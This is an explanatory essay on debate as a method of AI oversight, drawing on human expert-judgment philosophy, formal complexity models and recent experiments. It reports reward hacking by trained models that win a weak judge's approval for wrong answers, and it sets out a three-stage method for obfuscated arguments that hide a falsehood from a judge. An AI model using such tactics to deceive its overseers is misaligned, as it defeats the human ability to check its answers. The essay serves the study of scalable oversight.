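# Can a Lay Judge Learn the Truth from Debating Experts? The Human Record and Debate-Based AI Oversight

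## The judge who cannot check the experts

Scalable oversight is a field that looks for ways to supervise artificial intelligence (AI) systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot evaluate alone. One proposed method is debate, in which two AI systems defend opposing answers to a question and a judge picks one. The judge is a lay judge, someone who must decide between experts without the knowledge to check their claims, although a weaker AI model can also fill this role. Jurors, government ministers and voters have long had to decide between human experts in this way, and their record bears on whether debate can work.

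A puzzle from L. C. Epstein's book *Thinking Physics* shows the difficulty on a small scale. An iceberg with an air bubble inside floats in a bathtub that is full to the brim. When the iceberg melts, does the water spill over, stay at the brim or drop?

According to the book, the water level stays the same. If the bubble were moved to the top of the iceberg, the iceberg would weigh the same and so displace the same amount of water. Popping the bubble wouldn't change the weight either, and would leave an ordinary iceberg, which melts into exactly the volume of water it was displacing. A reader called neorich, who took the puzzle to an online physics forum, found this reasonable but also had an argument that the level must drop. Because air has weight, neorich reasoned, the iceberg displaces enough water to support both the ice and the air. When the ice melts, the air escapes into the atmosphere,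 and the meltwater replaces only the water displaced by the ice.

Someone who knows no physics has little basis for choosing between the two explanations. Both are short and fluent, and both start from the principle that a floating object displaces its own weight in water. The book is right. The forum argument counts the air inside the iceberg but leaves out the air outside it, which holds the iceberg up slightly, just as the water does. The bubble makes the iceberg bulkier, so it pushes aside more air, and the extra lift cancels the weight of the air in the bubble. But to a layperson this correction is just a third fluent explanation. Even people studying physics get the plain version of the puzzle wrong, in which an ice cube has no bubble. On a slide from the University of Illinois' *Physics 101*, students split 55, 17 and 29 percent among the three answers, so more than four in ten were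 wrong whichever answer was right.

### The debate proposal

Developers commonly train AI systems by asking people which outputs they prefer and rewarding the system accordingly. This stops working once people cannot tell a good answer from a bad one that looks good. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed to help the human rater by adding a second system with every incentive to find fault with the first. The basic game has five steps:

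1. Both systems receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won, under an instruction such as to favour whoever said the most useful true thing.
5. One system's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each to win more often.

The systems learn only from the verdict, and nobody tells them which answer is true. After training, the system can answer a user's question without a debate, as in step 2. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues also suggested training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates.

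"AI Safety via Debate" uses the example of choosing where to go on vacation. One system says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bali is ahead. The first replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The second answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has no further argument that it expects to change the judge's mind. The judge sees only the line of argument that two strong opponents thought most worth contesting, not a full survey of beaches, prices and weather. The paper argues, by analogy with complexity theory, that such a debate could in principle settle questions far too hard for the judge to answer alone.

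Debate-based oversight depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the claim holds, honesty is the winning strategy and training should produce honest debaters; otherwise, the same training produces skilled deceivers. They treated it as an empirical claim that could be true for some questions and judges and false for others.

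Irving and colleagues also worked through a case in which two AI systems dispute a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. One system identifies the first step it considers faulty, the other defends that step, and they narrow the dispute to a single inference. The judge may not understand the terms in that inference but can still see whether the conclusion follows from premises that both sides accept. Irving and colleagues expected readers to find this unsettling, and asked whether people are good at checking logic in words they do not understand.

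For years the proposal was mostly a plan, but it is now a working training method, at least where another AI model does the judging. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. When the judge saw only a solution, the model in training learned to win approval for wrong answers. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer. The critic needed a word limit, because without one it learned to win almost every time by writing long critiques, which the judge favoured. Other judges, including human ones, may share that kind of bias.

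### Why look at people

The comparison with courts dates from the original proposal. OpenAI's 2018 announcement of the idea, *AI safety via debate*, likens the two systems to "expert witnesses arguing to convince a jury". In the paper, Irving and colleagues observe that legal arguments include experts explaining details to judges or juries who don't know the field, and that knowing when such arguments reach the truth would help in designing debates for machines. They did not think the match was exact, because a lawyer has to argue for the client, whereas the systems in their game choose their own answers and may both choose the same one.

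Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, went further and urged researchers to run debates with people in the AI systems' place. One reason was that language models could not yet hold a serious debate, but now they can. The other was that much of the uncertainty lies with the judge. With the help of debate, a judge who gives up a bias once someone points it out would reach answers beyond their unaided ability, while a judge who welcomes flattering falsehoods would teach the debaters to supply them. There may be a threshold of judging ability above which debate works and below which it backfires, and nobody knew which side of it people fall on. Having better AI debaters does not settle that question, because it depends on the human judge.

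Irving and Askell's own first attempts were informal. Two debaters who knew theoretical computer science argued before a layperson about whether two classes of computational problem are probably equal, with one debater lying. The layperson picked the liar because he or she had misunderstood the question, which the honest debater could easily have corrected but never noticed. In a second debate, about how fast quantum computers can solve a certain logic problem, the judge could ask questions throughout. That judge picked the honest debater, as did everyone who later read the transcript. Irving and Askell did not offer these debates as data, but the first failed in a way that the theory leaves out, since the honest expert had the better case but was answering a question the judge did not have in mind. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how a team at OpenAI then studied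 debates between people more seriously, using puzzles from *Thinking Physics*, including one about an ice cube with an air bubble.

### Expertise gaps and information gaps

Debaters can have two kinds of advantage over a judge. An expertise gap is a difference in knowledge and skill that remains even when the debaters and the judge see the same evidence. In the iceberg puzzle, for example, the layperson knows every fact about the bathtub that the physicist knows but still cannot tell which explanation is sound. An information gap is a difference in access to evidence, and quoting the evidence can close it.

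In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) created a clean example of an information gap. Their debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, read a science fiction story and argued over a hard comprehension question about it. The judge could not see the story. In each turn a debater could reveal up to 250 characters of it, and the software highlighted genuine quotations so that nobody could invent one. Michael and colleagues call this an expertise gap, but their judges lacked the text, not the skill to read it. They note that, given unlimited rounds, the debaters could reveal the entire story and so remove the gap. A layperson shown all of *Thinking Physics* would still face a gap on the iceberg question, unless they also learned physics from the book.

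Hiding evidence from the judge became the usual way to test debate for practical reasons. In 2018, AI systems surpassed people on few tasks, so Irving and colleagues used debaters who knew more than the judge as a substitute for debaters who reasoned better. In their one experiment, the judge was a small image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, it named the digit correctly 59.4 percent of the time. When an honest and a lying debater each declared a digit and then took turns picking the pixels, the honest one won 88.9 percent of the time.

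It is unclear how far such results apply to an expertise gap. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested large language models (LLMs) on both kinds of task in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. When an article was hidden from the judge, debate clearly beat the judge's unaided answers. The advantage was small or absent on questions of mathematics, science and logic, where nothing was hidden. Irving raised the same issue in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, asking "What is the dimension along which the debaters know more?" In wiring a house, for instance, that dimension may not be knowledge of a text.

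### What a useful test needs

To score a judge's verdict, researchers first need an answer established independently of the debate, but debate is meant for questions that have no such answer. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk hosted by FAR.AI, explains the standard workaround, called "sandwiching". Researchers choose questions that experts can answer and the judge cannot, then see whether the procedure helps the judge answer as well as the experts. This favours questions with clear answers. The ethics and law scholar Sandra Wachter objected in Quanta Magazine that tests using such questions may offer little insight into matters that are not clear-cut or that call for nuance.

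Researchers must also measure how accurate the judge was before the debate, because a final score alone can mislead. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had AI systems debate little-known developments in science and technology. No text was hidden from the judges, so the debaters' advantage was expertise. Human judges who read a debate finished at 57.6 percent correct, which looks barely better than tossing a coin, but they had started at 41.3 percent and so gained 16 points. The AI model Claude Sonnet 4 finished higher, at 79 percent, but it had started at 85.3 percent, and its six-point loss was small enough to be chance.

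Starting accuracy does not settle the question either. Carro and colleagues deliberately recruited about half of their judges from people with a false belief about the general topic. If a group starts below 50 percent on a two-way choice, its accuracy will rise toward 50 percent even if the debate only makes its members doubt their beliefs. This could explain some of the 16 points, but not the part above 50 percent.

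Debate experiments therefore need comparison groups. The usual one is consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. One adviser argues to the judge without an opponent and answers the judge's questions, and the experimenters assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues doubled the adviser's word allowance so that the judge had as much to read per round as in a debate. They meant consultancy to represent a worst case of training on human ratings, in which an expert may be arguing for a falsehood and nobody is there to object. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a consultancy.

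In a consultancy experiment, the experimenters make the adviser wrong half the time, so a judge who simply believes the adviser will score 50 percent. The same judge would score 90 percent with an adviser who is right nine times in ten. Kenton and colleagues therefore called consultancy a weak baseline in their 2024 study and added a harder one, in which the judge answers without help. If judges do better with a procedure than with consultancy, but no better than they do alone, the procedure has protected them from a bad adviser without teaching them anything. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people who heard one adviser went from 51.3 percent to 48.8, in effect no change. That favours debate, although the debate and single-adviser groups had started ten points apart.

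Irving and Askell add further conditions. The false answer has to be plausible, or the honest debater may win only because the other answer is obviously wrong. The judge has to be able to check something, since no debate can help a judge who must guess the result of a coin toss that only the debaters saw. The liar also has to be good at lying, which is hard to arrange with human experts because they have mostly practised telling the truth. An honest win over a clumsy liar is little evidence of what a system trained to win would do.

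Little of the human record meets all of these needs. Philosophical analysis and formal models work out what a judge could infer under stated assumptions, but they don't measure how actual people judge. Real trials usually have no independent answer to compare with the verdict, though mock trials at least let researchers vary which experts the jurors hear. Many old scientific disputes now have answers, but people rarely recorded what lay onlookers believed at the outset, let alone what they would have believed after hearing one side. Public debates that poll the audience before and after do record beliefs, but the question often has no agreed answer. Only controlled experiments can supply the known answer, the starting accuracy and the comparison group together, and they use short exchanges, low stakes and questions that someone can already answer.

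## What a layperson can infer from hearing two experts argue

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates argues that someone who knows no medicine cannot tell a real doctor from an impostor. He is answering Critias, who defines temperance as a "science of science", a knowledge of what one knows and does not know, which ought to let a temperate person test other people's claims to knowledge as well. Socrates says that a doctor's knowledge is about health and disease. Testing a doctor therefore means checking whether what the doctor says about them is true and whether the treatment is right, and only another doctor knows enough medicine to do that.

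Tsouna (2022), in *The Argument from Benefit (169c3–175a8)*, reads the passage as an attack on Critias' idea of temperance, so Plato may not have thought patients as helpless as Socrates makes them sound. Socrates also considers only one kind of test, checking the medicine itself. A patient could instead ask how the doctor's earlier patients fared, or what other doctors think. Much of the later work on the problem is about whether such indirect tests work.

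The philosopher John Hardwig argued in two papers, from 1985 and 1991, that laypeople who rely on experts do so blindly, because they lack the experts' reasons. Hardwig still allowed that people can gain knowledge from experts. But if their trust is blind, they have no reason to trust one expert over another, and whether they gain knowledge depends on luck.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, accepts most of this description. A layperson usually doesn't have all the expert's premises, cannot judge how well they support the conclusion, and does not know the objections or the replies to them. But the layperson may still have reasons to think that the expert has good reasons, or better ones than a rival has. Similarly, a juror with no independent knowledge of a crime can compare two eyewitnesses who disagree by finding out whether each was at the scene and how good their eyesight is.

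Goldman looks for an equivalent in what he calls the "novice/2-expert problem", in which two apparent experts give incompatible answers to a question in their field. The novice has no opinions in the field worth relying on and no time to become an expert before deciding. Scientists are better off because they can judge a colleague partly by how often the colleague's views match their own. The novice also gets no help from the rule, held by some philosophers, that people may believe what they hear unless they have a reason not to. That rule would let the novice believe either expert, and the two cannot both be right.

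### Following the argument or judging the arguer

Goldman divides experts' statements into esoteric and exoteric claims. An esoteric claim belongs to the field of expertise, and a layperson cannot tell from personal knowledge whether it is true. An exoteric claim lies outside the field, and a layperson may be able to check it. Some esoteric claims use technical terms, but others use plain words. In the iceberg puzzle, anyone can understand the claim about lift from the surrounding air, but a layperson has no way to tell whether it is true.

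Listeners who have good grounds for accepting an argument's premises, and for thinking that the premises strongly support its conclusion, have good grounds for accepting the conclusion. Goldman calls this direct justification and thinks that a novice facing two experts will rarely get it. Many of the premises are esoteric, and the experts usually disagree about whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

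AI debate is partly an attempt to get around this obstacle. In Irving and colleagues' example of the enormous proof, the judge has to assess only one inference. Levy (2024), though sceptical about lay judgment, grants in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that choosing between two answers arguably takes less expertise than finding one, because the chooser can build on whatever the experts agree about. But narrowing a dispute helps only if a layperson can assess the point that remains, and a layperson cannot do that in the iceberg dispute.

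As the expertise gap widens, more of the argument becomes esoteric, until the listener may not even understand the evidence and has to judge the arguer instead. Goldman calls this indirect justification, and it depends on "dialectical superiority". Suppose expert A has an apparent rebuttal to every piece of evidence expert B offers, but B never has one to A's. The listener can't tell whether A's rebuttals are sound. Still, A seems to be doing better, and one explanation is that A knows more about the subject or is better at using that knowledge.

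The novice must first infer that the expert who performs better in the debate has greater expertise, because that best explains the better performance. The novice must then infer that the expert with greater expertise is more likely to be right. Goldman says that the result is not conclusive. He adds that quick, smooth answers may suggest that an expert has thought about the objections before, but he regards this as a much weaker sign.

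In *Experts*, Grundmann doubts that dialectical superiority is substantial evidence of expertise. If the listener just counts objections and replies, a quack can do as well as a real expert, or better. Counting only good objections and correct replies makes the test reliable, but only an expert could apply it. Goldman could answer that even an easily faked sign is some evidence if real experts show it more often than others do. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often they show it.

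### What winning is worth

Goldman gives no figures, but a simple example shows how the two inferences combine. Exactly one of two experts is right. The more expert of them is right with probability 0.8 and wins the exchange with probability 0.7. Being right gives no help in the exchange beyond the help that expertise gives. A listener who believes the winner can then be right in two ways:

- The more expert one wins and is right: 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.
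- The less expert one wins and is right: 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

The winner is therefore right with probability 0.62, which is 12 points better than a coin toss. A listener who knew which expert was better would do 30 points better than a coin toss. If polish alone decides who wins, and both experts are equally polished, each wins half the time. The winner is then right with probability 0.5, so the listener learns nothing from the exchange.

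| Chance that the more expert one wins | Chance that the winner is right |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.38 |

In the last row, the less expert debater usually wins, perhaps because of better coaching, so the listener would be right more often by tossing a coin than by believing the winner. Levy thinks something like this is normal. He writes that well-prepared debaters should "outshine genuine experts every single time", unless the experts are also skilled debaters. He offers no measurement to support this claim. Taken literally, it would mean that the winner in the example is right only one time in five.

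If the debaters are equally expert, as two copies of the same AI model would be, the same calculation gives each a probability of 0.5 of being right. The winner is then also right with probability 0.5, however good the listener is at spotting expertise. In that case, the verdict can be informative only if the true answer is easier to defend. Irving and colleagues make a claim of this kind when they say that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. Goldman's argument relies on a difference in expertise between the debaters, so it doesn't depend on that claim or support it.

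Goldman concedes that polish is a serious problem, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can look better informed than they are. This makes the use of indirect justification "a very delicate matter". The legal philosopher Scott Brewer goes much further. In *Scientific expert testimony and intellectual due process*, he imagines two groups of mathematicians disagreeing about whether Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem. A dozen people who are not mathematicians hear both groups and are asked to settle the question. Few would trust this procedure, but Brewer thinks that courts use one disturbingly close to it whenever scientific witnesses contradict each other.

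Brewer thinks jurors could avoid an arbitrary choice between experts only by understanding the aims and methods of science. Most do not understand them, so they go by credentials, reputation and demeanour, and Brewer calls the resulting choice "epistemically arbitrary". Goldman reports Brewer's view that demeanour is an especially poor guide where there is a lucrative market for it. A litigant can pay for a witness who comes across well, so the best explanation of a smooth performance may be the litigant's budget, which has no particular connection with the truth.

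If the winner really were right 62 percent of the time, winning would be weak evidence of being right, and "arbitrary" would be too strong a word. But Brewer is concerned with whether jurors have a justification for their choice, and jurors don't know which row of the table applies to their trial. They can't learn from the trial how often the more expert witness wins. Measuring that takes many disputes with known answers, and even then the figure may hold only for witnesses with similar coaching.

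### Evidence from outside the exchange

Goldman lists four other sources of evidence: the agreement of other experts, appraisals of the two experts by others who know the field, the two experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

Goldman argues that a novice shouldn't side with expert A just because nearly every other expert does, although agreement looks like the easiest evidence to use. His example is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand such followers make the guru's side look strong but add no evidence for it.

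He supports this with Bayes' rule, which says how far new evidence should change one's confidence in a hypothesis. What matters is how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, divided by how likely it would be if the hypothesis were false. Suppose an expert would believe the hypothesis with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. The ratio is 4, so a novice who began at even odds should become 80 percent confident. When a second expert agrees, the novice should multiply by another ratio:

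P(second believes it | first believes it, and it is true) ÷ P(second believes it | first believes it, and it is false)

For an equally reliable expert who reached the view independently, this ratio is also 4, and the novice's confidence rises to about 94 percent. For a follower of the guru, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and the confidence stays at 80 percent. A follower who copies the guru only 80 percent of the time, whether the guru is right or wrong, also has a ratio of 1. The second opinion counts only if its holder is more likely to agree with the first expert when the first expert is right. So a small group of careful, independent experts can outweigh a large group that copies its leaders. Goldman's example is that creationists would not become more credible than evolutionary scientists by outnumbering them.

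Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, agrees that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but rejects the general principle that opinions which are not independent add nothing. He holds that Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption, and he finds the examples unconvincing. He does see some truth in the principle, which he illustrates with economists' work on information cascades, in which people follow those who chose before them. But he still defends counting experts, with qualifications.

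A related argument by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey shows how a follower's opinion might add evidence. In Barnett's version, in *Belief Dependence*, Chad copies Beth's answer in a logic exam. If Chad would copy anybody, his answer is worthless as evidence. But if he first made sure that Beth was good at logic, his copying her is evidence that she is reliable. Barnett accepts this but still defends a version of the principle. He argues that an opinion adds nothing when one could have predicted it with certainty from an opinion already counted.

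Goldman's formula can accommodate Chad. A follower who checks a source is more likely to follow a good one, and so is more likely to agree when the source is right than when it is wrong, which puts the ratio above 1. The ratio stays at 1 for a blind follower. In practice, it is hard to tell which kind of follower one is counting. Goldman thinks laypeople can often presume some independence among scientists, because they expect scientists to criticise one another. He does not think this justifies siding with a modest majority, since the minority may be more reliable or more independent.

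Appraisals by other experts include credentials such as degrees and professional licences. Goldman treats these as another form of agreement. An institution awards a degree when its examiners believe the candidate has mastered the methods and facts they consider basic. The value of credentials therefore depends on the examiners' reliability, and they are little help in judging a dispute between two people who both have them. Researchers have separately used mock juries to test how strongly credentials and technical language sway jurors.

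An expert's interests are often easier for a layperson to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 percent of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. The difference could be partly because companies choose to test promising drugs, but a reader would still be wise to ask who paid. Goldman says that a novice who has good evidence of bias in one expert, and none in the other, may put more trust in the other. A bias shared by a whole field is much harder to detect, because it also affects the other experts the novice might consult.

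Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. They seem to raise Socrates' problem again, since the novice would have to know which of the expert's past answers were correct. Goldman's solution is that a claim can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. In 2000 only a specialist could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Likewise, a car owner who can't fix an engine can tell whether it runs after the repair. Some successes are also very unlikely to be luck, such as choosing a series of steps that lands a spacecraft on the moon.

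Checking experts' track records partly answers Socrates, because a patient can sometimes see that a treatment works without knowing why. A novice can also have reason to trust experts they have never tested, if experts with proven records trained them or vouch for them. But Goldman admits that novices will only occasionally know the records of the two experts they are comparing, and a juror can't leave the courtroom to look them up.

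### When both experts are skilled and want to win

Of the five sources, only agreement and track records keep much of their value when both experts are skilled and determined to win, and each does so only under certain conditions. Guerrero's *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts* explains why such cases are so hard. It examines what he calls "strategic expertise contexts", where a layperson knows that someone is an expert but has some reason not to trust them completely, because their interests differ. Examples include a doctor explaining why an operation went badly and a scientist applying for a grant. The expert need not be lying, but the layperson has to take the possibility seriously.

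Guerrero separates four things a layperson may need to know: whether someone is an expert, whether they are more expert than a rival, whether they are sincere, and whether a particular statement of theirs is likely to be true. When two real experts of similar ability argue, the first two do not help the layperson choose between them. The layperson still has to judge their sincerity and the truth of the particular statement, and a fine performance or a good degree is little evidence of either.

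Dialectical superiority is the first indicator that coaching undermines. Guerrero sees virtually no limit to what coaching can achieve, because the listeners are not following the technical content. A good coach would teach an expert to respond confidently to every objection, including those the expert cannot answer. The pattern Goldman described, in which one side repeatedly has nothing to say, should then almost never occur. If it does occur between two well-prepared opponents, it might be more informative than usual, but a listener would still have to know that they were equally prepared.

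Credentials are not much more helpful, since both sides can usually find someone who has them. Levy's examples include Frederick Seitz, a president of the US National Academy of Sciences who later allied himself with people spreading doubt about established science. Guerrero adds that interested parties can set up their own institutions and journals, which outsiders may be unable to tell from respectable ones. Even a real credential may be out of date. Grundmann mentions Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later denied that a virus causes AIDS.

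Knowing experts' interests helps a layperson decide whom to trust only when one side has more to gain than the other. When everyone in a dispute has something to gain, the layperson learns nothing new from disclosure. Levy notes that climate sceptics accuse climate scientists of chasing grants and prestige, and climate scientists point to the sceptics' funding. He does not think the two pressures are equally corrupting, but says that a novice who is seriously unsure whom to trust will struggle to compare them. In a debate, both sides have the same interest in winning, so that interest gives the layperson no reason to prefer either.

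Agreement among experts is a more reliable cue, because a debater cannot easily manufacture a consensus across a whole field. But a skilled dissenter can attack the way the consensus came about. Levy observes that climate sceptics often accept that most scientists disagree with them and attribute this to groupthink. To assess that charge, a layperson has to know how much scientists in the field ought to rely on one another. Some reliance is unavoidable. Papers can have hundreds of authors who cannot repeat each other's work, and a biologist may accept much of evolutionary theory on trust. Levy concludes that only someone who knows the field can say when reliance has gone too far.

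Grundmann is more hopeful. He suggests that laypeople treat membership of the scientific community as a mark of basic expertise and then follow any broad agreement among its members, unless they learn that the community has stopped working properly, as Soviet biology did under Trofim Lysenko. Novices can use this rule, but they have to trust scientific institutions from the start. Guerrero proposes a further safeguard. A neutral body would keep a public database of experts, and someone could poll a hundred of them at random to see how opinion divides, so that none would be chosen for their skill in argument or the side they take. The experts might still share a bias, though, and polling them wouldn't help on a question that hardly anyone has studied.

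Track records are the hardest evidence to explain away when anyone can see the results. Guerrero would also record an expert's integrity, including any history of faking data, misrepresenting opponents, repeating refuted claims or selling testimony. He also describes a way to hold experts accountable for a prediction. Officials responsible for protecting China Southern Airlines from the millennium computer bug were to be flying on one of its planes when the year 2000 began. A passenger did not need to understand the software to see that the officials had a strong reason to get it right.

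Clear records are scarce, however. Grundmann points out that history, philosophy and mathematics do not make predictions that a layperson can check. Even a mechanic's record is less informative than it looks. Levy says that new brake pads that work well show that the mechanic can fit them, but not that the old ones needed replacing. Experts arguing over Covid lockdowns could not agree on what the effects had been, so past results were as contested as the forecasts. Levy adds that when a record is clear and easy to understand, people have usually already used it to settle the dispute.

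Levy therefore concludes that philosophers should stop trying to solve the novice/expert problem. He compares a novice who applies Goldman's tests to a scientist who pronounces on someone else's field, a practice philosophers call epistemic trespassing. People do use the tests, and Levy thinks they can gain knowledge from them, but only by extending trust they already have. Those who trust mainstream universities trust the experts those universities endorse, and those who trust a dissenting institute trust its experts. Applying the tests more carefully would not make either group switch sides. Levy would rather change people's surroundings so that the signs they go by match reliability more closely, for example by giving reliable news sources a wider reach.

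His argument is strongest for the long-lasting disputes he chooses, but these are by definition the ones that easy tests failed to settle, so they are weak evidence of how often the tests work elsewhere. Goldman's eclipse is also an exception, since someone who watches the sky go dark on the predicted day needs no prior trust in astronomers. Neither point helps a judge who has only a transcript of two capable opponents arguing about an outcome nobody can yet observe, with no records to consult and no other experts to poll. If dialectical superiority is also worthless as evidence, the judge can learn the answer only by following some part of the argument directly, which requires the debaters to narrow the dispute to a point that a layperson can check.

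## Formal models of competing advocates and a weaker judge

Whether debaters can reduce a dispute to a point a layperson can check is partly a mathematical question. Irving and colleagues studied it using complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a simple computer program, gave the debaters unlimited ability, and worked out which questions the program could settle.

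### Questions too hard to check alone

Their result uses three classes of yes-or-no question:

- P contains the questions a computer can answer quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.
- NP contains the questions where a "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly, even if finding the proof takes very long. A giant sudoku may be hard to fill in, but a finished grid is easy to check.
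- PSPACE contains the questions a computer can answer with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of turns. A computer can try every line of play in the same small memory, one after another, but this might take longer than the age of the universe.

A quick judge working alone can settle questions in P, and one who checks a single adviser's proof can settle questions in NP. NP lies inside PSPACE, which researchers believe is much larger. But a proof that the first player in a game can force a win would have to cover every reply the opponent might make, which is far too much for the judge to read.

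Two debaters can settle the matter by playing the game. Suppose Alice says that the first player can force a win, and Bob denies it. Alice then plays first. If she is right, she has a good answer to anything Bob does, so with perfect play she wins. If she is wrong, Bob has a way to stop her. The judge only has to know the rules and count the score. In symbols, Alice is right if

∃x₁ ∀y₁ ∃x₂ ∀y₂ … H(q, x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …) = 1

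Here q is the question, the x's are Alice's statements, the y's are Bob's, and H is the judge's final check, which gives 1 if Alice wins. The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". The formula is true if Alice can win whatever Bob says, choosing each statement after hearing his earlier replies. With a single statement by Alice, the formula describes NP. If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, it describes PSPACE. A judge who can do only quick computations can therefore decide any PSPACE question, as long as both debaters play perfectly.

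Counting prime numbers, one of Irving and colleagues' examples, shows how the dispute shrinks. Suppose Alice says there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. She has to split her total between the lower and upper halves of the range. Since the total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob picks that half. Alice then splits its count in the same way, and they continue until one number is left.

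| Range in dispute | Primes, according to Alice | Actual primes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 2 |
| 9 to 12 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 to 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 |

The judge has to check that Alice's halves add up and that 9 is three times three. Twenty halvings would be enough for a range of a million numbers. If Alice had told the truth at the start, she could have given correct figures at every step, and Bob would have had no false figure to challenge.

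### The last step

The same method works for an argument with 1,024 steps, one of which is false. Alice defends the argument and states what it has established at the halfway point, so that each half can be checked separately. Bob, who knows where the mistake is, says which half contains it. They repeat this with those 512 steps, then 256, and after ten halvings one step is left. The judge only has to decide whether that step is sound.

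Debate greatly helps a judge who is good at checking single steps. A person who gets each step right 99 percent of the time would have about one chance in 30,000 of checking all 1,024 without a mistake. In a debate, the same person has to check only the last step, and so is right 99 percent of the time. But if the last step is an esoteric claim that the judge gets right 55 percent of the time, the verdict is also right 55 percent of the time. Halving shortens the argument without making any step easier to understand, so it would not help a layperson with the iceberg puzzle.

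Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) further reduced the demands on the judge's time. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, they calculated how many bits (zeros or ones) a judge has to read. In their main technique, Alice writes out the result of every step of a computation and Bob names one he considers wrong. The judge reads which step Bob named, Alice's result for it, and the two earlier results it depends on. If there are 1,024 steps and each produces one bit, the judge reads 13 bits, ten to find the step and three to check it. For the whole class of problems that debate can decide efficiently, the amount of reading grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. The result assumes all-powerful debaters and a judge who makes no mistakes, so it doesn't show how much the judge has to know.

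Irving and colleagues called the comparison with complexity classes an analogy, since people are not programs. Later papers model human judgment as an "oracle", a black box that takes a question and returns an answer. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) takes this approach and aims to solve hard problems with as few oracle queries as possible. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that such formal analyses treat human judgments as defining what is correct. They can guarantee that a debate reaches the answer people would reach by judging every step of a long procedure themselves, but if people misjudge a step, the "correct" answer includes their mistake.

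Some of the small questions may also have no obvious answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how relevant an experiment is to whether an AI system is scheming. Breaking a large safety assessment into parts could leave a judge with many such questions, on which even experts disagree.

### Mistakes that neither debater can find

In the halving example, Bob knows which step is false. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that in debates between people, the honest debater often did not know this. A dishonest debater could build an argument so long that the honest one could not find the mistake, despite knowing that the conclusion was false. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

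Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes that nobody has published. A quick test shows that the number is not prime without revealing its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, because there are none below some number X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without factoring the number. The honest debater can prove that the quick test works, but the dishonest one can reply that the proof must contain a mistake somewhere.

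Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to cause much trouble in practice, because an honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than running the test. They worried more about the physics puzzles they had been using, which included the iceberg. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct such an argument for every one of those puzzles. Their method has three stages:

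1. Start with the answer to defend, which may be false.
2. Choose a related claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong.
3. Argue that this claim is true and supports the answer, then defend the claim in the same way.

After many repetitions, the debater has either reached a true claim, which is easy to defend, or collected so many false assumptions that almost any conclusion is easy to support. Each claim looks like something an honest debater might say.

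An honest argument may be no shorter than a dishonest one, because an expert often knows an answer through concepts and intuitions built up over years and has to replace them with long explanations for a layperson. Barnes and Christiano diagrammed an honest argument about icebergs. The diagram had more than 20 points, and only one branch had reached a checkable one. They thought the honest debater would probably lose if the judge ruled on a particular point, and would have to redo that part of the argument to include the lift from the surrounding air.

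The judge therefore sees much the same thing in both cases. One debater says a long argument probably contains no mistakes, the other says it probably contains one, and neither can point to a mistake. If the argument has 1,024 steps and one is false, a judge choosing steps at random would have to check 973 of them for a 95 percent chance of finding the false one, so the debate would have saved hardly any work.

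Checking more steps also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* models a person who reviews a claim through a series of checks and rejects it as soon as one fails. One of its examples is checking a conference schedule for conflicts. Suppose a schedule has 20 requirements and breaks one of them. A reviewer who made 60 random checks without error would still miss the problem about 5 percent of the time. But if the reviewer wrongly failed a satisfied requirement 1 percent of the time, they would reject a perfect schedule 45 percent of the time over 60 checks. With an opponent who knows where the conflict is and points it out, the reviewer needs only one check.

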